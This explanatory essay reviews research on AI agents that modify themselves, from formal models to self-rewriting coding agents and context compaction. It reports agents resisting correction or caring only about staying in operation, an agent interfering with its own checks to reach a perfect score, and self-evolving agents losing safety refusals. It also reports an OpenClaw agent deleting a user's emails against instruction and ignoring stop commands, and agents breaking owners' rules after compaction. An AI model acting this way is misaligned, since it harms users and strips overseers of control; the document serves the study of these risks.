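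*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an agent named Emmy who, unlike AIXI, is part of the world she acts on. She can't reason as AIXI does because she can't treat herself as indivisible and is too small to store even one complete hypothesis about the world that contains her. She can also improve herself, so she has to consider, as AIXI never does, whether a change to herself will help and whether it will leave her goals intact.

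### How AIXI can represent its own death

AIXI is not entirely blind to its own end. Some of the programs it considers may run forever without producing the next percept, so the probabilities of all possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing part as the probability of death. For a history h and an action a, it is

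L(h, a) = 1 − Σ P(e | h, a),

where the sum runs over every possible percept e. If the percepts that could follow a jump have a total probability of 0.9, the agent gives itself a one-in-ten chance of dying. Death here means that no percept arrives, and without a percept the agent can't choose another action.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent which maximises reward treats this missing probability exactly like a trap that gives zero reward forever. AIXI therefore assigns death a value of zero although nobody programmed one in, and whether that value is good or bad depends on the other rewards. Suppose staying alive gives a reward of 0.6 at every step. Death gives 0, so the agent avoids it. Subtracting 1 from every reward reduces the reward for staying alive to −0.4, but death still gives 0, so an agent that knows its environment will take any action that leads to certain death. In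 ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting the same amount from every reward does not change which policy is best.

Martin and colleagues suggest a safety device based on this result. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself into something dangerous. They call the proposal tentative and admit that such an agent would be a hazard. The proposal also assumes that the agent will find a way to die that harms nobody else, which the mathematics does not guarantee.

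An agent that doesn't know its environment has the further problem that it can learn only from steps it has survived. Suppose AIXI starts with even odds that its surroundings are safe or carry a 10 per cent risk of death at each step. Each step it survives multiplies the odds that they are risky by 0.9. After 20 steps, it puts the probability that they are risky at about 11 per cent. If they are risky, the next step still carries a 10 per cent risk of death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the danger on its actual path shrinks to zero over time, whatever the true risk. In a world where one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff, AIXI never jumps, so it gets no misleading evidence from surviving jumps and continues to believe that a jump might kill it.

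This answers only part of the anvil argument. AIXI can represent an anvil that kills it, but it still cannot represent one that leaves the computer running and makes its later choices worse, because it calculates as if it will be either dead or as good at choosing as before.

### The whisky and the gold

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small test of this intermediate kind of damage. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid, losing 1 point per step and earning 50 for reaching a gold coin. The episode ends when the agent reaches the coin or after 100 steps. The grid also contains a flask of whisky, which earns the agent 5 points if it drinks it. But drinking raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so that it moves in a random direction nine times out of ten. The agent receives a signal indicating whether it has drunk. The designers wanted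 it to walk around the flask.

An invented layout makes it easy to estimate how many steps the agent adds by drinking the whisky or by going around it. The agent starts at the closed end of a corridor one cell wide, with the whisky in the next cell and the gold five cells beyond that. A side path around the flask adds two steps. The estimate assumes that a sober agent makes no mistakes. It also ignores the side path after the drink and assumes that a random move is equally likely to go in any of the four directions. The drunk agent then moves towards the gold with probability 0.1 + 0.9/4 = 0.325 and away from it with probability 0.225. Otherwise it bumps into a side wall. Without a time limit, it needs about 37 further steps on average to reach the gold. With the limit, it runs out of time in about 4 per cent of episodes.

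| | Walk around the whisky | Drink, then walk straight | Drink, then stumble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps | 8 | 6 | about 37 |
| Points for whisky | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Average points for gold | 50 | 50 | about 48 |
| **Average return** | **42** | **49** | **about 16** |

The outcome in the middle column can almost never happen, because the drink prevents the agent from walking straight, but some learning algorithms choose as if the agent still could.

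An off-policy learner estimates how well it would do by following the best policy, even while it behaves differently. The standard example, Q-learning, updates its estimate for each move towards the reward it received plus the value of the best next move. An on-policy learner estimates how well it does with its actual behaviour, including slips. Sarsa, for instance, uses the value of the next move it actually makes instead. In the invented corridor, Q-learning values the drink at 49 and chooses it over the 42 points for walking around. Sarsa values the drink at about 16 and walks around. The signal that it has drunk doesn't help the Q-learner, because straight ahead is the best direction whether it is drunk or sober.

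Leike and colleagues found the same split. They trained an algorithm called Rainbow for a million steps in its usual off-policy form, and it learned to drink the whisky. When they replaced its update rule with Sarsa's, it learned to avoid the whisky. They had removed a standard component of Rainbow, which adds up the rewards from several consecutive real moves before each update. When they restored it and set it to three moves, the algorithm quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because the summed rewards already reflected its own stumbling.

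Rainbow was a recent game-playing algorithm in 2017, and the result is now of historical interest, but the difference between the update rules is mathematical and still holds. Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt later studied this difference more generally in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021). They considered any setting in which an agent's policy specifies one action and the agent performs another, including cases of self-damage. Some common algorithms ignore such interference, while others act, to varying degrees, to avoid the kinds that reduce their reward.

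An agent can avoid the whisky without a self-model. Sarsa has no representation of its exploration rate, but it gives a low value to the cells it moves through erratically after a drink. It would still accept the damage for a large enough reward. In the invented corridor, it would start to drink if the whisky gave more than about 31 points.

### Whether all learning would count as self-modification

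Leike and colleagues use "self-modification" in the wide sense, to include changes that an agent's actions trigger "either intentionally or accidentally". They even include changes to code that never runs, which do not affect later behaviour.

There is a good case for including accidents in the definition. If an action can alter the program that chooses the agent's actions, a theory that treats the agent as separate from the world will mispredict what happens next, whether or not the agent intended the change. Either way, designers have to build an agent that can cope with such actions. A definition limited to deliberate changes would also exclude the whisky case, since a simple Q-learner has nothing that could count as wanting to be drunk.

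The obvious objection is that every act of learning would then count as self-modification, which would make the term useless as a warning. For example, when a Q-learner walks into a wall, it lowers its estimate of that move's value. Its own action has caused a lasting change to the numbers that determine its behaviour.

Everitt and colleagues don't count ordinary learning as self-modification, because one fixed rule produces all of the learner's moves. But if any fixed rule connecting history to action is enough to exclude a case, nothing ever modifies itself. "Walk straight until you have drunk whisky, then stumble" is such a rule, and so is "steer straight until a weight falls on the computer, then pull to the left".

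The reply works if the rule has to be the agent's original program. We can then give that program the complete record of what the agent did and perceived, and compare its next moves with the real agent's. For the Q-learner that hit a wall, the original program rebuilds the same estimates and behaves the same way, so the agent has only learned. For the agent that drank, the original program keeps its old exploration rate and mostly walks straight, whereas the real agent stumbles. The robot with the dented computer also fails to match its original program, so both it and the agent that drank have modified themselves in the wide sense.

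This test requires a list of the original program's parts, which the owner draws up by choosing a boundary for the system. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) suspect that self-modification may not even be definable for an agent embedded in its world, because no clear boundary separates the agent from the world. The test still works for an owner who has the list, but without one there is no answer to this objection.

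### An offer to become a simpleton

The whisky harms an agent that doesn't take the harm into account. In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring asked whether an intelligent agent would harm itself knowingly. In their thought experiment, the agent can get an extremely high reward, more than it could earn any other way, if it changes itself into a simpleton that can only repeat some default action from then on.

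The Alignment Forum's page *Simpleton Gambit* explains that a utility-maximising agent will give up its intelligence in exchange for maximum reward, because no other choice gives it as much utility. Intelligence was useful to the agent only as a way of getting reward, which it now gets without being intelligent, so it has damaged itself only by its designer's standard.

Orseau and Ring compared how four types of agent should respond to an offer to become a simpleton in return for what they seek. A reinforcement learner seeks reward, so the offer of reward suits it. A goal-seeking agent should accept if the offer guarantees its goal. A prediction-seeking agent seeks observations that match its forecasts, so it could also accept if its future would be simple and repetitive. A knowledge-seeking agent seeks observations that teach it something. Becoming a simpleton would end its experiments,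 so it has reason to refuse unless the environment is guaranteed to provide informative observations without them.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a companion paper by Ring and Orseau, gave the same four types of agent a "delusion box", which lets an agent control its own inputs. The box undermined the utility function of every type except the knowledge-seeking agent. In a further version, the environment could also read and rewrite the agent's program, which made the agent mortal.

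The test of intention by Ward and colleagues distinguishes the simpleton from the drinker. If the agent were going to become a simpleton anyway and be rewarded for it, accepting the offer would gain it nothing more. Becoming a simpleton was therefore its means to the reward, so it modified itself in the narrow sense. An agent that foresees the effects of whisky might still drink it for a very large prize. Even if its exploration rate were going to rise to 0.9 anyway, it would have to drink to earn the prize, so the stumbling is a foreseen side effect.

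An agent that is mistaken about the offer can also harm itself by accident, even though it changed itself deliberately. If it makes itself a simpleton and the reward never comes, it no longer has the abilities it needs to recover, and its payoff is very low.

### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

In the whisky test, the agent has to discover what the drink does. Leike and colleagues contrast this with models in which an agent edits itself directly and knows the consequences. One such model, by Everitt and colleagues, shows exactly where the line between accidental and chosen harm lies.

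In Everitt and colleagues' model, each action also selects the agent's next policy. A policy that could select any policy would have to choose from a collection larger than itself, which leads to a contradiction. The agent therefore selects names for policies, such as the text of computer programs. Formally, a policy self-modification model has four components, (Ǎ, E, P, ι), which are the actions that affect the world, the percepts, the names, and a function ι that turns each name into a policy. At step t the agent chooses a pair (ǎ(t), p(t+1)), and at the next step it follows the policy ι(p(t+1)). Some policies have no name, so no agent can adopt them.

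The agent's utility function, u, assigns each moment a score between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. In a second version of the model, the agent can also choose its next utility function. Agents in these models differ in which utility function they use to evaluate the future and which policy they assume will choose later actions.

| Agent | Value of an action | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
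|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[u(t+1) + γ × future value if the present policy continues] | Seeks it | Lives only to survive |
| Ignorant | E[u(t) + γ × future value if the present policy continues] | Indifferent | Damages itself |
| Realistic | E[u(t) + γ × future value under the policy it has selected] | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

The hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have at the time, so adopting one that always returns 1 is optimal. With γ = 0.9, the total would be 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the highest possible. A chess program that averaged 0.6 by honest play would get only 6, so a hedonistic one would exploit the bug that lets it rewrite its measure of success. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might then care only about staying in operation to enjoy its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. In milder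 cases, it would be indifferent to being switched off.

The ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, which protects it from that temptation. But it assumes that its present policy will make all its later choices, even if it modifies or damages itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that it therefore gives an action the same value whether or not the action also alters its policy. Since it may break ties in any way, it may rewrite itself into something useless or damage its own circuits. In practice, it would rarely take a tie for the agent to damage itself. For example, a rover that could save a minute by scraping past a rock would consider the time saved but not the dent in its computer.

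Everitt and colleagues say that agents with a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant, a claim that generalizes the anvil argument. The Q-learner makes a similar mistake about whisky, because it values the drink as if it would still walk steadily afterwards. Everitt and colleagues add that ignorance in their sense doesn't strictly require a lack of knowledge, since an agent could model self-modification accurately and still use a formula that leaves it out.

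The realistic agent judges the future by its current utility function and correctly predicts that the policy it selects will determine its later choices. If rewriting its measure of success would lower its average score in real chess from 0.6 to 0.1, it leaves the measure alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. It may still make harmless changes, such as one that speeds up its calculations. In 2012, Bill Hibbard showed that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. The newer theorem covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

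Even in theory, the result protects only the utility function and the policy, so a realistic chess-playing agent might still tamper with the board program that reports its wins. The protection can also be unwanted, because the agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct an error in the original utility function. If they meant it to explore by trying actions that look slightly worse, it may modify itself to stop. The model assumes that the agent knows what each of its changes will do, and Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step.

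### Small errors in choosing one's own changes

The realistic agent is also a perfect optimiser, and no real system is. Tětek and colleagues asked what happens if an agent's choices are only nearly optimal. They define an ε-optimizer as an agent whose expected discounted utility falls short of the best available by no more than ε. An agent that can't modify itself stays within this margin in every situation, by definition. For an agent that can, the guarantee covers the policy it starts with, and later policies may be much worse. Measured from step t, the expected loss can reach

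min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ)).

The first term comes from discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ when the agent makes its first choice, so even a disastrous loss can stay within a small margin if it comes late enough. The second term is the most the agent can lose.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agent starts within 1 per cent of the maximum of 10. The possible loss grows to about 0.26 at step 10, 1.25 at step 25 and the full 10 by step 45. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this bound. Each of its policies selects the next one in a fixed series. With these numbers, the agent acts perfectly for 44 steps and then does something worthless forever. Discounted to the first step, that endless failure amounts to a loss of slightly less than 0.1. If the agent discounts future reward less, with γ = 0.99 and the same error of 1 per cent, total loss becomes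 possible only after about 460 steps.

Errors in what the agent knows don't grow in this way. Tětek and colleagues found that, for perfect optimisers with a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or too much impatience, the ability to self-modify didn't worsen the bound on their losses. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent can lose at most 0.2 out of a possible 10 from an error of 0.01 in the utility of each moment, and at most about 1.65 from an error of 0.01 in its beliefs. These limits are the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. An agent with mistaken views still picks successors that are good according to those views, while an agent that chooses carelessly may pick a successor that isn't good by anyone's standards.

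Tětek and colleagues list ten assumptions behind these results, including that the agent can make any change to itself at any time, that its changes have no other effect on the world, and that no human can correct it. They analyze the worst case and say that not every such agent will do so badly. The lack of human correction is probably the assumption that matters most for real systems, since an owner who inspected the agent at step 44 could stop the series there if they could see the next policy in advance.

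How much the harm matters also depends on why the agent discounts the future. If later losses do matter less, the agent has lost at most 0.1 and there is no reason to object. If the designers care about the long run and introduced discounting only to make the calculation manageable, they may get an agent that deliberately hands control to a worse version of itself because the loss looks negligible. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that could reason accurately about its own fallibility would be more reluctant to change itself.

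## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

Unlike the formal agents that choose their own next policy, a program that edits real software rarely knows in advance what a change will do, so it has to make the change and see what happens. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this repeatedly, starting as a simple coding agent and rewriting its own code to become a better one. The only purpose of each edit is to change how later versions work, so the system is among the clearest working examples of self-modification in the narrow sense.

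The starting agent consists of a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), and a small Python program with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The agent can rewrite the Python program, including its tools, its prompts and the order of its steps, but the model's weights stay fixed.

### How the loop works

Each round has four steps.

1. Choosing a parent. The system keeps an archive of earlier versions and draws one at random. The odds favour versions that score well and have few working children. Each version gets the weight w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n), where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of its working children. A version that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine working children its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of an untried version that solves only 20 per cent.
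2. Proposing an edit. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It picks one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer. The parent then carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
3. Testing the child. The child first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On the main benchmark, a child that solves over 40 per cent of these and ranks in the archive's top two goes on to another 140.
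4. Keeping or discarding. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit a body of code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system discards all other children.

The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks it was given, against 20.0 per cent for the starting agent. The run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. Many later versions built on one mundane edit. The starting agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it, but a descendant gained a tool that replaces a single passage and reports an error if the passage occurs more than once.

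A second benchmark, Polyglot, has shorter tasks in several programming languages. The score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. The 50 tasks were not easier in general, because the starting agent scored about the same on both sets. Picking the best of many versions by their scores on a small test favours those that happened to do well on it, so 30.7 per cent is the fairer figure.

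There is good evidence that most of the gain is real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which had played no part in its selection. With a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its score rose from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent. The best Polyglot agent, which the search had tested with OpenAI's o3-mini, gained little more than one point when Zhang and colleagues ran it with either of two Claude models. How much an edit helps can evidently depend on which language model the agent uses.

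### Half of the children could not edit code

In the SWE-bench run, 51.3 per cent of the new agents kept the basic ability to edit code. With one new agent per round over 80 rounds, that is 41 usable agents and 39 broken ones. All 80 edits were equally deliberate, since they came from the same procedure with the same aim, so intent does not distinguish the usable agents from the broken ones. The screen in the fourth step tests only what a new agent can still do, and would also reject one whose code had been corrupted by a faulty disk.

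Whether the 39 failures count as self-damage depends on what counts as the system. If the system is a single version, the parent wrote a faulty successor but was not harmed. If the system is the archive together with the loop, it changed itself 80 times and lost 39 branches, none of which it needed. An agent that edited its only copy would have stopped at the first such failure, because it would have lost the editing ability it needed to repair itself.

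The screen catches only the worst damage. A child agent that runs but codes badly will pass, as Zhang and colleagues intended. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them. But a comparison of four variants suggests that keeping weaker agents works only if the system can go back to other versions.

| Variant | SWE-bench score | Polyglot score (50 tasks) | Children that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
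|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Always edits the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Keeps only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

The variant in the last row applied the same screen as the full system but made almost no progress, because each poor edit became the starting point for the next one. The third row suggests that agents that have become better at programming also produce fewer broken child agents. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full experiment only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the smaller differences in the SWE-bench column may be partly due to chance.

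The agents could not edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, such a loop could make unsafe behaviour worse with each generation. They ran every agent in a sandbox and report no malicious behaviour in the main runs. In a side experiment with a different goal, one agent reached a perfect score by interfering with its own checks.

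### Proof instead of testing

Half of the system's name comes from a much stricter design. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how to express statements about a formal system within the system itself.

The machine starts with one program that acts on the world and another that searches for proofs. It also has a list of axioms, which describe its hardware, its own initial code, what it knows about its surroundings, and a utility function. The search program tries out pairs of a rewrite and a proof until it can prove that

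u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the present program and go on searching).

The right-hand side includes every better rewrite that the machine might find later, so a proof shows that the rewrite is better than both keeping the present program and waiting for an alternative. The proof must also cover the further changes that the new program will make. This is Schmidhuber's answer to what stops a later change from being destructive. The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly, only to prove which is larger. If it can double the speed of a subroutine using almost no extra resources, the proof may be short.

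Zhang and colleagues argue that a machine that accepts only changes it can prove are improvements would have to ignore nearly every improvement to a real AI system. For example, whether a coding agent would benefit from a new tool for running tests depends on how the language model inside it responds to the tool, and nobody can write down axioms that settle this. Even when a proof is possible, it guarantees nothing about the real machine if the axioms describe that machine incorrectly. Testing needs no axioms, but it shows only how a version did on the tasks it attempted.

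Proof and testing can lead to opposite decisions about the same change. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, like the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, uses its current utility function to judge every change, even a change to that function. Schmidhuber notes that if repeating one action forever earns the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the program that searches for proofs. It would then be much like Orseau and Ring's simpleton. The Darwin Gödel Machine would discard such an agent at once because the agent could no longer edit code.

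The success-story algorithm, an earlier practical method used by Schmidhuber and his colleagues, lies between the two. It let a learning program modify itself while running, and from time to time undid the modifications that had not increased its rate of reward. The program had to keep running with a bad change until the next check and still be able to reverse it. Testing a child while the parent stays in an archive avoids both difficulties.

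### Successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving itself. Later systems drop this assumption in different ways. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from researchers at the Saudi university KAUST, judges a version by how well all its descendants do, according to the survey *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). Its designers prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing this quantity exactly would be enough to imitate Schmidhuber's machine. Under this measure, an edit that raises an agent's score counts as damage if it leads to poor descendants. The drops in score in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent count as gains because they led to that agent.

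*Hyperagents* (2026) lets the system change the most about itself. In the original machine, people wrote the procedure that decides what to improve, and no agent could alter it. The newer system can edit the procedure it uses to propose and apply changes, and it also works on tasks other than coding. This makes a new kind of damage possible, because an edit could leave an agent as good as before at its tasks but worse at proposing improvements. A test of the tasks alone would not detect this.

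The highest-scoring successor is probably a system by Liu and colleagues. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that it scored 78.3 per cent on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3 per cent on Polyglot, and that the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7 per cent on the same 60 tasks. These systems ran on different language models, so the scores don't show how much of the progress came from better self-modification methods.

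### Edits that worked and did harm that nobody sought

An agent can pass every coding test after an edit and still have lost something its owner values. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for such losses in agents that improve themselves by four routes: retraining the model, storing memories, collecting tools and redesigning the workflow. They measured how the agents handled harmful or risky requests, which the improvement process was not designed to change. As remedies, they tried a simple instruction for three of the routes and some extra safety training for the model.

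| Route | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safe answers on a safety test | above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Refusals of requests for harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | Refusals to adopt software with hidden malicious code | no earlier figure | 7.28% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Refusals of requests for harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

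The model in the first row belongs to the Absolute-Zero family, whose models invent coding problems and train on their own solutions. Shao and colleagues found that every model they tested became less safe after training on self-generated data, although such data need not contain anything harmful. Safety fell gradually in two models that they followed over 200 training steps. A computer-use agent that trained itself on its own recent failures stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

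A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B wrote down strategies after each of three rounds of SWE-bench tasks. Its weights didn't change, but with the strategies in its context, it refused far fewer requests for harmful code, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Adding an instruction to treat its memories as references rather than rules restored about a quarter of the lost refusals. A control with unrelated text of the same length would be needed to tell whether the strategies themselves did the harm or any long stretch of coding notes would have.

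Memory can also cause harm suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved well for dozens of rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn good ratings, and by round 60 its behavior had deteriorated sharply. In a related test with 40 cases, leading models often did whatever their memories showed had earned good feedback, even against the interests of the user or the company. None of them did so without the memories. The researchers wrote those memories by hand, so the test shows how models use misleading memories, not how often agents form them.

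To test tool-making, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and prompted the agent to write a tool, such as one for unpacking archive files. The second could make the tool dangerous, for instance because an archive contained a file path designed to reach outside the target folder. Averaged over eight language models, 65.5 per cent of the second tasks ended unsafely. The figure of over 76 per cent in the paper's introduction is the rate for the worst model. Unlike the other experiments, the tool experiments had no earlier measurement for comparison, so they show that agents build and accept unsafe tools but can't show that the agents used to be more careful.

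AFlow, a search method, redesigned an agent's workflow for ordinary programming exercises over 20 rounds. The winning design generated three separate answers, then chose or combined the best. This seemingly harmless change made refusals less common because the selection step favoured detailed answers, and working harmful code is more detailed than a refusal. If a single attempt ends in refusal 36.3 per cent of the time and the three attempts are independent, all three will be refusals in 0.363³, or about 4.8 per cent, of cases. This rough estimate is close to the measured 5.6 per cent, which suggests that the model refused as often as before on each attempt and that the new workflow discarded most of those refusals.

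This workflow would have passed a screen like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, because the agent could still write code. Each remedy recovered some of what the agents had lost, but none restored all of it in the cases where Shao and colleagues had an earlier figure for comparison.

### Edits that can end learning

Losing refusals is more serious if the owner can't train them back in. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) argue in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* that an agent's edits can also undermine its ability to learn, even if every edit looks like an improvement at the time.

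The argument rests on a standard idea from the theory of machine learning. A learner picks a rule from a family of rules, and the richer the family, the less the learner can conclude from a given set of examples. Suppose the rules divide numbers into "small" and "large" at some cut-off. If such a rule fits a hundred examples, it will probably fit the next one, because few of the possible ways to label a hundred numbers match any cut-off. If the family is so rich that some rule fits any set of labels, a perfect fit is no evidence about the next example. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way, which is 1 for the cut-off rules.

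Wang and colleagues consider an agent that can enlarge its own family of rules. It accepts an edit whenever it can prove that the edit raises its utility immediately, whereas Schmidhuber's machine has to consider everything that follows from a change. The agent's utility rewards a good fit to the data it has and gives a small bonus for greater capacity. If there is always an edit that raises the VC dimension by 1 and fits the present data at least as well, the agent will keep accepting such edits without end. Eventually no fixed number of examples can guarantee that what it learns will hold for new cases.

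Their main theorem states exactly when the guarantee survives. Write H′ for any family of rules that the agent could reach by following its own decision rule. Learning remains possible, whatever the source of the data, if and only if

sup VC(H′) < ∞.

One finite limit must cover every family of rules the agent could ever reach, so it isn't enough for the present family to be small. In this analysis, edits to the agent's architecture, or to how it chooses edits, matter only by changing which families it can reach.

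Wang and colleagues propose two gates to keep an agent within the limit. An edit must reduce the error on separate validation data by more than a set margin, and the new family must stay below a cap that depends on the amount of training data. With high probability, each accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least a chosen amount τ, which also limits the number of edits. If the error starts at 0.40, the best rule under the cap has an error of 0.30 and τ is 0.02, the agent can accept at most five edits. In one of their experiments, an agent with a cap ended with a test loss of 0.350, compared with 0.409 for an agent without one.

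This evidence is weaker than the theorem. Large neural networks often learn well with far more capacity than the classical theory allows, and an agent that loses a guarantee covering every possible source of data may still do well on the data it actually meets. Wang and colleagues reply that one oversized model may do well, but that risk builds up over hundreds of edits. Any real computer also has finite memory, so capacity cannot grow without limit, and what matters in practice is whether it grows faster than the data. Giving an agent a bonus for capacity is also unusual, though Wang and colleagues note that an agent without one can still cross the boundary if nothing stops it from adding capacity.

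*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that if an agent edits away its ability to generalise from a few corrections, people also lose the means to repair it, because human feedback and safety training work by teaching the system something.

### One edit under two descriptions

AFlow added the three-answer step to raise a coding score. It would have had the same reason to add the step even if the refusals had been certain to disappear anyway, so by Ward and colleagues' test, losing them was not part of its aim. The search also did not predict the loss, since it measured only performance on the exercises. The edit was therefore a deliberate change to the system's workflow that accidentally damaged its safety. The 39 broken children of the Darwin Gödel Machine fit the same pattern, although their damage showed up in the first ten tasks.

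But an owner who has read Shao and colleagues and repeats the search without testing for refusals can expect the same result. For that owner, the damage is a foreseen side effect, even if the search itself is no better at predicting it than before.

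## Agents that lose their instructions when they shorten their memory

The agents that Shao and colleagues studied became less safe when they added notes to their memory. An agent can also change by losing text. When a language model's context (the text it reads to produce its next output) grows too long, most harnesses replace the older part with a shorter summary, which is called compaction. If the summary leaves out one of the owner's rules, the agent continues without that rule.

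### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent running on her Mac mini to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting messages without asking.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts about the incident and a description of her screenshot. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed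 all the processes.

Accounts of the damage differ. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling a conference audience that the agent deleted the entire inbox. According to the agent, it had trashed or archived hundreds of messages. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only a reported attempt to delete emails.

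The explanation for the deletions rests on Yue's statement that her large inbox triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. None of the published accounts includes the compaction summary, which would show whether the instruction was missing. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, someone suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find, but might have missed one. A leftover instruction could have made the loss worse, or caused the deletions by itself.

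Losing the original instruction also cannot explain why the agent ignored the new ones. Yue's messages may not have reached the model while it was working through a series of commands. Readers quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* told her that OpenClaw's code recognises a plain "stop". If so, it may have treated her longer messages as ordinary conversation. Both explanations are guesses without a full log.

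### How an agent shortens its context

Developers measure context in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and every model has a maximum. The owner's instructions and every email the agent reads count towards it. Compaction usually happens in five steps.

1. The harness compares the number of tokens in use with a threshold. Most harnesses set it at 90 to 95 per cent of the maximum, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. OpenClaw's *Compaction*, a documentation page for a later version than Yue's, gives 75 per cent or less. A user can also start the process with a command.
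2. The harness chooses a cut-off point. It sends the older messages to a language model and asks for a summary. Some harnesses keep the most recent messages word for word, while others summarise everything.
3. The model writes the summary. By default this is the same model that has been doing the work, though an owner can choose another.
4. The harness puts the summary in place of the older messages. OpenClaw keeps the full transcript on disk, but the model no longer receives it.
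5. The model continues from the summary. At the next compaction, that summary is itself part of the older text, so the new summary is partly a summary of a summary.

An agent's memory is shortened when it reaches a set number of tokens, not because anyone has decided that the agent should forget a rule. In many agents, the model that was following the rule also writes the summary that leaves it out.

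Developers have tried to keep users' messages from being lost. In the later version of OpenClaw, if the history is too long for the summarising model to read in full, the harness reserves a quarter of the space for the user's older messages. This makes the model more likely to read an instruction like Yue's, but it can still leave the instruction out of the summary.

### The same request before and after a summary

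Suppose an assistant has a standing rule never to email anyone outside the company, so it refuses to send a draft contract to an outside lawyer. It then reads a long series of files, and the harness compacts the conversation. When someone asks again, the assistant sends the contract. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tests this scenario experimentally.

Each session begins with a rule, continues with ordinary work and ends with a request that the rule forbids. Five of the nine tasks involve company rules, such as a $100 spending limit, and four involve things that many models refuse to do anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. A program checks the agent's final command, for instance to see whether the recipient's address belongs to the company. No command actually runs. Chen tested seven models from different developers under seven conditions, in 1,323 sessions.

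None of the 189 sessions ended in a violation when the rule was in the context. After one compaction, 30 per cent did, compared with 47 per cent when there was no rule, so one compaction removed nearly two-thirds of the rule's effect. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after compaction, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, the model behind Ash, each did so in 59 per cent of sessions.

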